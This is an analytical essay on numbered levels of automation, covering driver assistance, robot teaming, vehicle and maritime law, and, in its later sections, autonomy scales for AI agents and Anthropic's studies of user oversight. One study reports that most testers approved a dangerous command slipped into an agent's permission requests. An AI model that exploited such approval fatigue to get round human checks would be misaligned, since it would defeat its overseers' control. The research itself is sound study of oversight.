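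Kaber's driving example shows why the later phases matter. Early driver assistance handles frequent, fairly simple hazards and leaves rarer, harder ones to the driver. Drivers who rely on it get less practice and may become worse at handling the hard ones. Kaber describes a paradox that arises when these skills fade faster than engineers can automate the same hazards. A car could stay at Level 2 while its driver became less able to take over. To notice this, the carmaker would have to follow drivers for months or years.

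### Levels as sets of permitted actions

A more recent method gives levels a definite job in choosing between designs, and doesn't need a general law about how people respond to them. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, define each level by the actions that the automation is allowed to take. (The abbreviation stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers control physical equipment together.) One version of a driver support system might only be allowed to warn the driver, while another could also brake. Designers can then test each version in four steps:

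1. A program simulates a person who perceives the situation, decides and acts, in cycles of about 50 milliseconds.
2. A learning algorithm puts the simulated person through many sequences of situations and builds a simpler model of how they respond.
3. Another program treats the task as a game between the automation and everything it can't control, including the person. The automation wins if it has a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the other side does within the model.
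4. If there is no such strategy, the designers improve the model of the person or allow the automation more actions. If there is one, they check it against the full simulation.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried this on a car that follows another along a single lane. They divided the gap to the car in front, measured in seconds, into four bands. The algorithm produced a driver model with 13 states, each with one response per band, for a total of 52 transitions. The controller could leave the driver alone, give a warning or force the car to brake. It had to stop the rear car from overtaking the one in front, which on a single lane means preventing a collision. It could brake only when it detected a hazard. The program found a winning strategy.

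This improves on a table of levels because it gives a designer a reason to reject a particular version. If the automation can't win with warnings alone, the designer knows that warnings are not enough for the modelled driver. But so far Hajnorouzi and colleagues have tested one controller with all three options and have not compared it with a version that can only warn. They have not yet used the step that improves the driver model or tested the controller with real drivers. In a printed sample of the simulation, the car's acceleration also differed from the one the driver chose in two of the three steps in which the controller should have left the driver alone throughout. A delay between decision and movement might explain this, but the researchers don't comment on it.

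Designers should also watch for the method's bias toward automation that can take more actions. If the driver model stays the same, adding actions can never turn a win into a loss, because the automation can always ignore them. A version that can also brake will therefore do at least as well as one that can only warn. But real drivers may pay less attention once they know that the car can brake for them, so designers would need a new driver model for each version to avoid repeating the substitution myth.

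These levels also have little in common with the numbered ones. Under J3016, a car that only warns its driver and brakes briefly in an emergency is at Level 0, so several versions that Hajnorouzi and colleagues could distinguish with their method would have the same SAE level. The list of permitted actions makes the comparison possible, and the comparison would work just as well if the versions had names instead of numbers.

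### Levels as a source of ideas

The best example of using levels to generate designs comes from Sheridan. In 2018, the year of his pessimistic commentary, he and Inagaki used the ten-level scale to find alternatives to the timed takeover request at SAE's Level 3. An engineer starting only from the SAE definition might not have thought of all of them.

The scale suited this problem because the problem was small. It involved one decision, one person and one machine, and the question was who has authority when the person doesn't answer. Sheridan and Verplank had designed their table for something close to this. But the scale supplied only the options, and Inagaki and Sheridan needed a separate calculation to rank them. Level 5 on the ten-level scale suggested the version in which the system stays on until the driver takes over. To build it, engineers would also have to decide how the car recognises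 that someone is really driving and not just resting a hand on the wheel, and level 5 doesn't help with that decision.

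## What can describe automation in place of one ladder

Once engineers have settled who makes a decision, they still have to work out what information the person and the machine must exchange. Passengers want to know whether they may fall asleep, and regulators have to decide where a car may drive. Shneiderman's two axes and the Defense Science Board's framework help with broad design choices. The more detailed proposals mostly serve either designers or the public, and each should help its users answer their question better than a level does, with an effort they can manage.

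### Who relies on whom

Interdependence analysis looks at how people and machines doing a joint task rely on each other's actions and information. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) separate reliance that the task requires from reliance that only improves performance, neither of which is shown by a level of automation. A robot that can't open a door needs someone to open it. A warning to watch one's step is optional, but the paper suggests that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they handle such help.

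The method has five steps:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list the capacities each one needs, such as sensing, judging and acting.
2. List the possible teams, with one member performing each subtask and the others supporting.
3. Rate the performer on each capacity as reliable, not fully reliable, insufficient alone or incapable. Rate each supporter by whether they could supply something essential, improve reliability, improve efficiency or add nothing.
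4. Choose which relationships to support, and derive what each member must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Build the design, check whether it has upset any other relationship, and repeat.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Terrence Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles by itself but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A simplified table for this small task looks like this:

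| Capacity | Robot as performer | Person as supporter | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Reliable | Adds nothing | The person can see the obstacle too (observable) |
| Judge whether the robot can pass | Not fully reliable | Improves reliability | The robot always asks when it is unsure (predictable), and the answer changes what it does (directable) |
| Drive on or go round | Reliable | Adds nothing | Nothing more |

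The requirement in the top row exists only because of the row below it, since a person can't judge an obstacle they can't see. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. None of Sheridan's ten levels describes this exchange, in which the robot asks a person for a fact and decides for itself if nobody answers in time.

### Picking up a hose

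Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Each of the 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second.

For picking up the hose, the team's table showed that the robot could neither recognise the hose nor check its own grip. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not try to automate that. The delay meant that an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put a lot of work into making the walking software reliable.

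The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because nobody could check the grip along the way. Playing the sequence one step at a time let the operator check, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five competition runs, the team used 50 of these scripts. Half ran without intervention, and the team recovered from all eight that failed.

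Operators gave 99 per cent of their arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. If the team had kept only this most-used control and removed the clumsier joint-by-joint ones, it would have failed three of the five runs.

IHMC scored 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. The result is stronger evidence for the team's ability than for the method, because the method's inventors also used it and reported the result, and nobody built a second system without it for comparison. The inventors acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it.

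The team's later results make luck an unlikely explanation. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team placed first or second in all three phases of the wider competition. At the 2015 finals, which used real robots, IHMC came second and Carnegie Mellon third. The Robot Report describes both teams as letting the operator take over when the robot was in difficulty.

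*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) provides broader evidence, covering 20 of the 23 finalists. Teams tended to perform better if they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's, among other features. This supports designing for the operator and robot together, whether or not a team draws up Johnson's tables. But the finding is a correlation, and the best engineers may simply have been better at everything, including this balance.

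The main drawback is the work involved, since designers need a full task analysis before they start and have to revise the table as the design changes. Even so, IHMC's engineers, who had only nine months to prepare, thought the method saved them time by helping them avoid the hardest automation. The method is still in use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, credits it as the direct motivation for the screens on which experts program and supervise a humanoid robot.

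### What each part of the car is for

Work domain analysis begins with the purpose of a system and uses a five-layer diagram to trace how the system's physical parts serve that purpose. In a car, for example, a map shows route information, which supports route planning, which makes travel more efficient, which contributes to personal mobility. Every part must connect to the purpose through a chain of such links, so it is easy to spot a benefit that nothing in the lower layers supports.

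In 2024 Lintern and Zhang, of Monash University and the Chinese carmaker SAIC, applied this to the SAE levels. They drew a diagram for a Level 0 car, then added automation to make diagrams for Level 2 and Level 4. They put safety, efficiency and productivity in the layer of benefits. Productivity here means being able to do something else during the trip. A review of more than 40 surveys found that these are the benefits people most often expect from automated cars.

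At Level 2, nothing in the diagram supported productivity, because the driver has to keep watching the road. The link to safety got a question mark. Automated steering needs visible lane markings, but snow hides them from both the cameras and the driver, and may also make the road slippery. The driver then has to take over a car that handles differently than it did a few minutes earlier, after a period of not feeling it through the wheel and pedals. The definition of Level 2 requires the driver to take over but doesn't describe how these problems occur together.

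Lintern and Zhang checked the diagrams against six accidents, four at Level 2 and two involving Level 4 test vehicles. In one of the Level 4 accidents, an automated shuttle stopped safely behind a truck, which then reversed slowly into it. After considering the six accidents, they marked safety as uncertain at Level 4 too.

A question mark records the researchers' judgement, which measurements can later replace, as Waymo's crash record has for one Level 4 system on city streets. Lintern and Zhang also relied on their own experience as drivers to fill gaps and validate the content. They left out professional passenger transport, so the diagrams omit a robotaxi's remote staff. The method is most useful for finding questions before anyone has built a car to test. It requires a trained analyst and many documents, and the finished diagrams are too crowded to be useful to a car buyer.

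### Distance, numbers and shared control

*The 4D LINT Model of Function Allocation* (Cabrall, Sheridan and colleagues, 2018) keeps the scale from human to computer and adds three dimensions: how far the controller is from the vehicle, how many vehicles each controller has, and how the arrangement changes over time. In the model's code, manual driving is 1.1.1, because the controller is on board, human and in charge of one vehicle. A self-driving car is 1.5.1, and the code changes to 3.1.1 if the car hands over to a remote human driver.

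The code can describe one person leading a convoy of trucks, which a level assigned to each truck would miss. It describes Waymo's cars less well, because their remote agents advise the car but don't drive it. The code 1.5.1 leaves these agents out, and 3.1.1 overstates their control. Cabrall and colleagues offer examples but report no experiment, and readers would need a key to understand the codes. For now, the scheme is therefore most useful for prompting designers to consider more than the person in the driving seat.

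Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report draws a simpler distinction between traded control, in which the person and the computer do the same task at different times, and shared control, in which they do it together. Control is shared, for example, when the steering wheel gently pushes towards the centre of the lane while the driver steers. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) argue the case for each and agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. They found few studies that compared the two directly, so their conclusion is more a hypothesis than a result.

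A system's level doesn't show how it responds when the driver steers. Lintern and Zhang point out that turning the wheel switches off Tesla's automated steering, whereas Cadillac's stays on if the driver steers briefly. Both systems are at Level 2. A driver used to the Cadillac could let go of a Tesla's wheel after steering briefly and wrongly expect the car to steer.

### Stating the conditions

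Stayton and Stilgoe wanted developers to replace the level with a statement of conditions, including the place, the road and its digital equipment, traffic rules, and how cyclists and pedestrians behave. They wanted separate statements for testing and for ordinary use, but they did not draft a statement or try one out on readers.

Waymo's troubles in November 2026 show what one could add. California's order of 11 November, which followed the incidents on freeways near San Francisco, changed the permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Until then Waymo had used freeways in five of its operating areas, which Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists. A short statement of conditions would have changed as follows:

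| | Early November 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | 4 |
| City streets in its service areas | Yes | Yes |
| Freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County | Yes | No, by order of the state |
| Freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Yes | No, by Waymo's own decision |

Someone planning a ride to the airport could use every row of this table except the top one.

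But the statement for early November would not have warned anyone about construction zones. Even if it had excluded them, the cars would still have driven in. *Roads & Bridges' Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 earlier cases in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Waymo told the federal regulator that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". A car can stay within its conditions only if it detects when it is about to leave them. A useful statement would therefore also include how the car detects each limit and how often it has failed to.

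The Phoenix closures were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. If the company needs road authorities to send it such plans, receiving them is also one of the conditions.

Conditions can also change within minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials close an area to automated vehicles during an emergency and require any already inside to leave. A printed leaflet couldn't include such changes in time, so companies would need to send updated conditions to the cars and give passengers a shorter version.

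### What the driver has to do

Buyers may care less about roads than about their own duties. Philip Koopman, a researcher on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, and Mobileye, the supplier whose heads dislike the line between Levels 3 and 4, have each proposed categories based on the driver's role. They correspond roughly as follows:

| The person's role | Koopman | Mobileye |
|---|---|---|
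| Drives, with help | Assistive | Eyes on, hands on |
| Watches the road while the car drives | Supervised | Eyes on, hands off |
| Need not watch the road | Automated | Eyes off, hands off |
| Has no role in the driving, and need not be there | Autonomous | No driver |

The two schemes can classify a car differently if it steers itself but requires a hand on the wheel. Mobileye's labels put it in the top row because of that requirement. Koopman's emphasis on responsibility suggests the row below, since the person is supervising. His choice seems safer, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else. But a driver can follow Mobileye's labels without an explanation. Koopman also has a separate category for testing with a trained safety driver, which would settle the argument over whether to call a test car Level 4.

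Little evidence supports either scheme, and plainer wording did not reliably help in the surveys by Seppelt and colleagues. Mobileye also sells products that match its categories. A label for the driver's role can't replace a statement of conditions, because it can stay the same when the conditions change. Waymo's cars, for example, have had no driver both before and since the freeway ban.

Betz and colleagues keep the SAE levels as a measure of who is responsible, describe the operational design domain in moderate detail, and add a scale for how mature the system is. This could distinguish a Level 4 system that carries paying passengers in a city from a Level 4 prototype on a closed site. They have sorted existing systems this way, which shows that the scheme is usable, but they have not tested whether it helps buyers or officials make better decisions. The maturity scale is also numbered,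 so people could misread it too.

### Laws without levels

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the SAE levels to assign responsibility. A vehicle counts as self-driving if its designers intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. The Act then divides the duties:

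| Who | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer | How the vehicle behaves when it is driving itself |
| The user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is able to drive it | Matters other than the driving, such as insurance, and the driving itself once the time allowed for a handover has run out |
| The licensed operator, if the vehicle has no user-in-charge | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as breakdowns |

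While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. This rule makes it clearer than "Level 3" does whether someone reading on the motorway could be prosecuted for the car's driving.

The Act also requires more than the manufacturer's intentions, which are enough to set a level under J3016. A car isn't travelling autonomously under the Act if someone is watching the road, ready to take the wheel, whatever its designers intended. The drawback is that the Act leaves a lot to later regulations and to judgements about what is safe. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so courts have had little chance to test these definitions.

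Ships are a harder case for a single ladder, because the crew can move ashore without the computer doing any more. When the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, reviewed its rules for autonomous ships, it used four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Who runs the ship |
|---|---|
| One | A crew on board, with automated processes and decision support |
| Two | People elsewhere by remote control, with a crew on board |
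| Three | People elsewhere by remote control, with no crew on board |
| Four | The ship's own operating system |

A ship at degree one may steer itself for hours while its crew stands by, whereas someone ashore may steer a ship at degree three the whole time. The IMO described the degrees as non-hierarchical and accepted that a ship could operate at several of them in one voyage. That is easier to believe than SAE's similar claim, because the degrees combine where the people are with how much the machine decides.

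The IMO used the degrees to organise its review, and has since moved towards describing how and where each ship is meant to operate. Its draft code for autonomous ships uses modes of operation and an operational envelope, which is much like a car's operational design domain. Under the code, a human master remains responsible for every ship but need not be on board. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one in July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Until then, countries can apply their own rules to trials in their waters.

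### The case for keeping the numbers

Defenders of levels can fairly object that these alternatives are slower to use, harder to explain and thinly tested. An interdependence table can't be condensed into a headline the way "Level 4" can. Engineers around the world already share the SAE definitions, and lawmakers have built on them. California's rules for automated vehicles, for example, use SAE Levels 3 to 5 to define which vehicles they cover. Replacing the levels would also force carmakers and suppliers to renegotiate contracts that use them, which could easily create new confusion.

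The complaint about missing evidence applies to levels as well as to the alternatives. Nobody has shown that engineers who use levels design better systems than engineers who use interdependence analysis, or that buyers understand "Level 2" better than "eyes on". The alternatives have had less testing, but researchers have had decades to produce such evidence for levels. The extra time the alternatives take matters less for designers, who have to decide what an operator can see and change whether or not they use a table. For the public, a longer description has a real drawback, because people skip manuals and a page of conditions could leave a buyer knowing less than three plain words would.

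Much of the objection to the levels no longer applies if they are used only for purposes they suit. California uses them to decide which vehicles need a permit, then writes the conditions into the permit, so it could bar Waymo from freeways without changing the definition of Level 4. Without changing any contracts, a regulator could require advertisements and permits to state the driver's duty first, in plain words, and to give the operational design domain with the level, as SAE already asks.

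## Numbered levels for AI agents

Numbered levels have also spread to software agents. These are AI systems, built on language models, that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE levels into six levels of agent autonomy, from a system that acts only as a person dictates to one that needs no oversight. They combine the autonomy level with ratings of how much an agent can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can handle, and call the result an agentic profile.

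### Two scales with the same words

An earlier scheme comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In the paper's abstract, they hoped their framework would be useful in the way the levels of autonomous driving are. Their main scale ranks ability, and a second one describes the AI's role in working with people. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define their levels by the user's role instead:

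| Level | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: the person does everything | – |
| 1 | Tool: the person controls the task and automates minor parts | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point |
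| 3 | Collaborator: works with the person as an equal | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work |
| 4 | Expert: leads, while the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Approver: steps in only to clear obstacles or approve consequential actions |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: can watch the agent and switch it off, but nothing more |

"Consultant" and "collaborator" change places because one scheme names the AI's role and the other the user's.

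Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. In their example, a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. At Level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 3 the agent writes the plan and asks which literature to explore further, and at Level 5 it delivers a finished report. Morris and colleagues link autonomy more closely to capability. They say greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level designers should choose.

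The two definitions of Level 5 nearly contradict each other. Morris and colleagues define a Level 5 system as one that can safely work without continuous oversight and consult people when needed, and they listed it as "not yet unlocked". Feng and colleagues define a Level 5 agent as one that gives the user no way to take part, and by 2025 they could already name examples, such as a research system called The AI Scientist. Someone who compared only the level numbers would overestimate the progress between the two papers.

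### One coding agent, four configurations

Consider a coding agent that can read a project's files, run commands to test its work, and publish changes for other people to use. For each of these, the owner can block the agent, make it ask first or let it act freely. Four possible configurations are:

| Configuration | Read files | Run commands | Publish changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Freely | Blocked | Blocked |
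| Apprentice | Freely | After asking | After asking |
| Night worker | Freely | Freely, on a computer with no network connection | Blocked |
| Clerk | Documentation only | Blocked | Freely |

Feng's levels measure only user involvement, so an explainer that works unattended would be at or near Level 5. The apprentice can do more than the explainer but involves the user more, so it would be at a lower level, which depends partly on who plans the work. Yet the apprentice could damage the project if its user approved a bad command, while the explainer can't change anything.

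Feng and colleagues recognise this difference and use the word "agency" for an agent's capacity to act, which depends partly on its tools. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give agency its own five levels, from working only with supplied text to making changes that are hard to undo. A separate agency level distinguishes the explainer from the apprentice, but two numbers still leave out some of what an agent can and can't do. Safin and Balta's higher levels typically include the abilities of the lower ones, so the clerk's level may not show that it can publish a change but can't run a test.

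Configurations have no single order, even when ranked only by what the agent may do. The night worker has more freedom than the clerk to run commands but less freedom to publish. Three permissions with three settings each give 27 configurations, and in 162 of the 351 possible pairs, each configuration allows more than the other on at least one permission. This part of the critique of Sheridan's ladder therefore also applies to agents.

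The permissions also depend on one another. On a computer with a network connection, an agent that can run any command can use one to publish a file, so a separate rule about publishing achieves little. The night worker can't do this, but only because its computer is offline. Whether a change can be undone also depends on where it goes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts saving changes to a code repository as reversible. That is reasonable for a private project, but if an agent publishes a password, someone may copy it before the owner can delete it.

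An owner could avoid these problems by setting autonomy separately for each kind of action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends setting a level for each class of task by balancing the expected harm against the cost of human review. By contrast, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. If the level alone decided the controls, the explainer would get stricter controls than the apprentice.

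Real products are also hard to place. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied Feng's levels to 30 products, using public documents and correspondence with developers. It put ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4, depending on the user's request. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, was at Levels 1 to 3 while someone designed an agent and could reach Level 5 once the agent was running. Feng's scheme requires an emergency off switch at Level 5, but the index found no documented way to stop Breeze's agents. A reader therefore can't assume that an agent rated Level 5 has an off switch.

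### Whether a higher number means a better model

In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a user can switch between permission modes with a keyboard shortcut. According to Anthropic's documentation, the product, not the model, enforces the permission rules. The same model can therefore go from needing approval for actions to acting without permission checks, and its level on Feng's scale can rise without any change in its ability.

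Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, use two separate scales for this reason, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows. They describe two of the company's own systems:

| System | Capability level | Allowed level | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and repairs gaps in drilling data | 4 | 3: acts under supervision | A bad repair could corrupt other data |
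| Advises engineers on oil and gas wells | 3 | 2: gives advice only | A wrongly sized part is hard to replace once it is down a well |

The cases illustrate the distinction, but they include no failure rates for either system and no comparison with versions that have more freedom, so they can't show that the company chose the right limits.

On some other scales, a higher number does require more ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied only at Level 2 of a scale by Mirsky, although they could send email, manage files and run commands. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person, which these agents could not do reliably. An official who took Level 2 to mean "closely supervised" would seriously misjudge these agents.

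Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, put several scales side by side in one table. At Level 4, one column describes AI that acts and then informs a person, while another describes AI that can do day-long tasks. An agent that could do day-long tasks but needed approval for each action would be at Level 2 in the first column and Level 4 in the second.

### How people grant autonomy

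Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, measures what users let agents do. The researchers used two sources: whole sessions in Claude Code, and individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. Experienced users did so more often, and they also interrupted the agent more:

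| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who give up after ten. These users are also hard to place on a single scale of user involvement, because their approvals fall while their interruptions rise.

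Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth stayed steady when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits and changes to the product also mattered. This supports Feng's claim that an agent's capability alone doesn't determine how much autonomy it has in use.

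For the second source, Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 actions for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks on computer systems scored 1.1 and 8.0. About 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. These scores and percentages are Claude's estimates. The researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, and they couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one.

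### What is left for the user

People may approve an agent's action without examining it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to act. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

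The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from Bainbridge's work on monitoring, and this part of the older critique seems to apply fully to agents. Feng's levels would show that the user approves fewer actions in auto mode, but they don't include the automated check that reviews actions in the user's place.

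People gave more thought to larger decisions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval and 3 per cent of requests for single actions. In the February study, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and users most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical context (32 per cent). Users also have to decide which actions need permission. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a request.

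The agent therefore changes the user's work, as critics of the substitution myth would predict. In another 2026 report, Anthropic says that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, but this doesn't show how much of that time they spend directing it or how long the same work would take without it. Some human work does disappear. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

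### Levels as a warning

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use an ordered scale to argue against reaching its top. Their five levels describe how much of a program the model controls:

| Step | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
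| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next |
| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, because the model writes and runs new code |

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each step gives the model control that a developer or user had before.
2. The model's mistakes can then do more harm. A false statement can lead to the wrong choice of tool, and later to a chain of wrong actions.
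3. Risks to safety, privacy and security therefore increase with autonomy. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can increase too.
4. Semi-autonomous agents can provide benefits while people keep some control, and full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify its risks.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

An ordered scale suits this purpose because the argument depends only on the order of the levels, not on equal steps between them. The scale also shows that the top level doesn't have to look desirable. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to adopt such levels widely so that users can see how much control they are giving up.

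Mitchell and colleagues based their argument on a review of research, products and news coverage, not on accident rates. Anthropic scored some actions as risky even though they involved little autonomy, but this doesn't refute the argument, because the scores compare different tasks. A test of the argument would compare the same task with more and less human control. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. The testers who approved dangerous commands are some evidence for this objection. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that people should improve their oversight, not give it up.

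The scale works less well as a rule about which agents to ban. The apprentice writes and runs new code, so it is on the top step of the table, where the "system" is in control, even though a person approves every command. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and this definition would exclude the apprentice. A ban on the top step would also miss the clerk, which can publish something harmful without running any code.

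### Where agents differ from cars

The idea that each level is harder to build than the last is less convincing for agents than for cars. Mercedes needed redundant brakes and steering to go from Level 2 to Level 3, whereas a Claude Code user can move to a higher level by pressing a key. Making an agent reliable enough to leave alone is still hard, but the user can raise the level before anyone has done that work.

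There is also little sign so far of the technical bias that Stayton and Stilgoe saw in the driving levels. A comparable bias would lead developers to improve models and neglect the environments agents run in, such as sealed-off computers that limit the damage an agent can do. Staufer and colleagues found such isolation documented for only nine of the 30 products, but they don't link this to numbered levels.

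Some readers treat higher levels as better. AGI Friday's *Levels of Autonomy*, a blog post that puts driving, writing and coding on one ladder, says programmers who aren't at least experimenting with Levels 3 and 4 are "missing out". The designers of the agent scales are more careful. Feng and colleagues warn that more autonomy doesn't simply mean a better agent, and Morris and colleagues note that using no AI may be best for teaching, enjoyment or safety.

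Feng and colleagues also propose tying an agent's level to its operating conditions, much as SAE asks people to state the operational design domain. An independent body would certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. Feng and colleagues suggest finding the level by testing the agent first without a user and then with increasing help until it reaches a pass mark. An agent that passes without help would count as Level 5. This partly undoes their separation of autonomy from capability, because a skilled agent that normally consults its user might also pass alone. Certifiers would also need to record how often the agent consults people when they are available.
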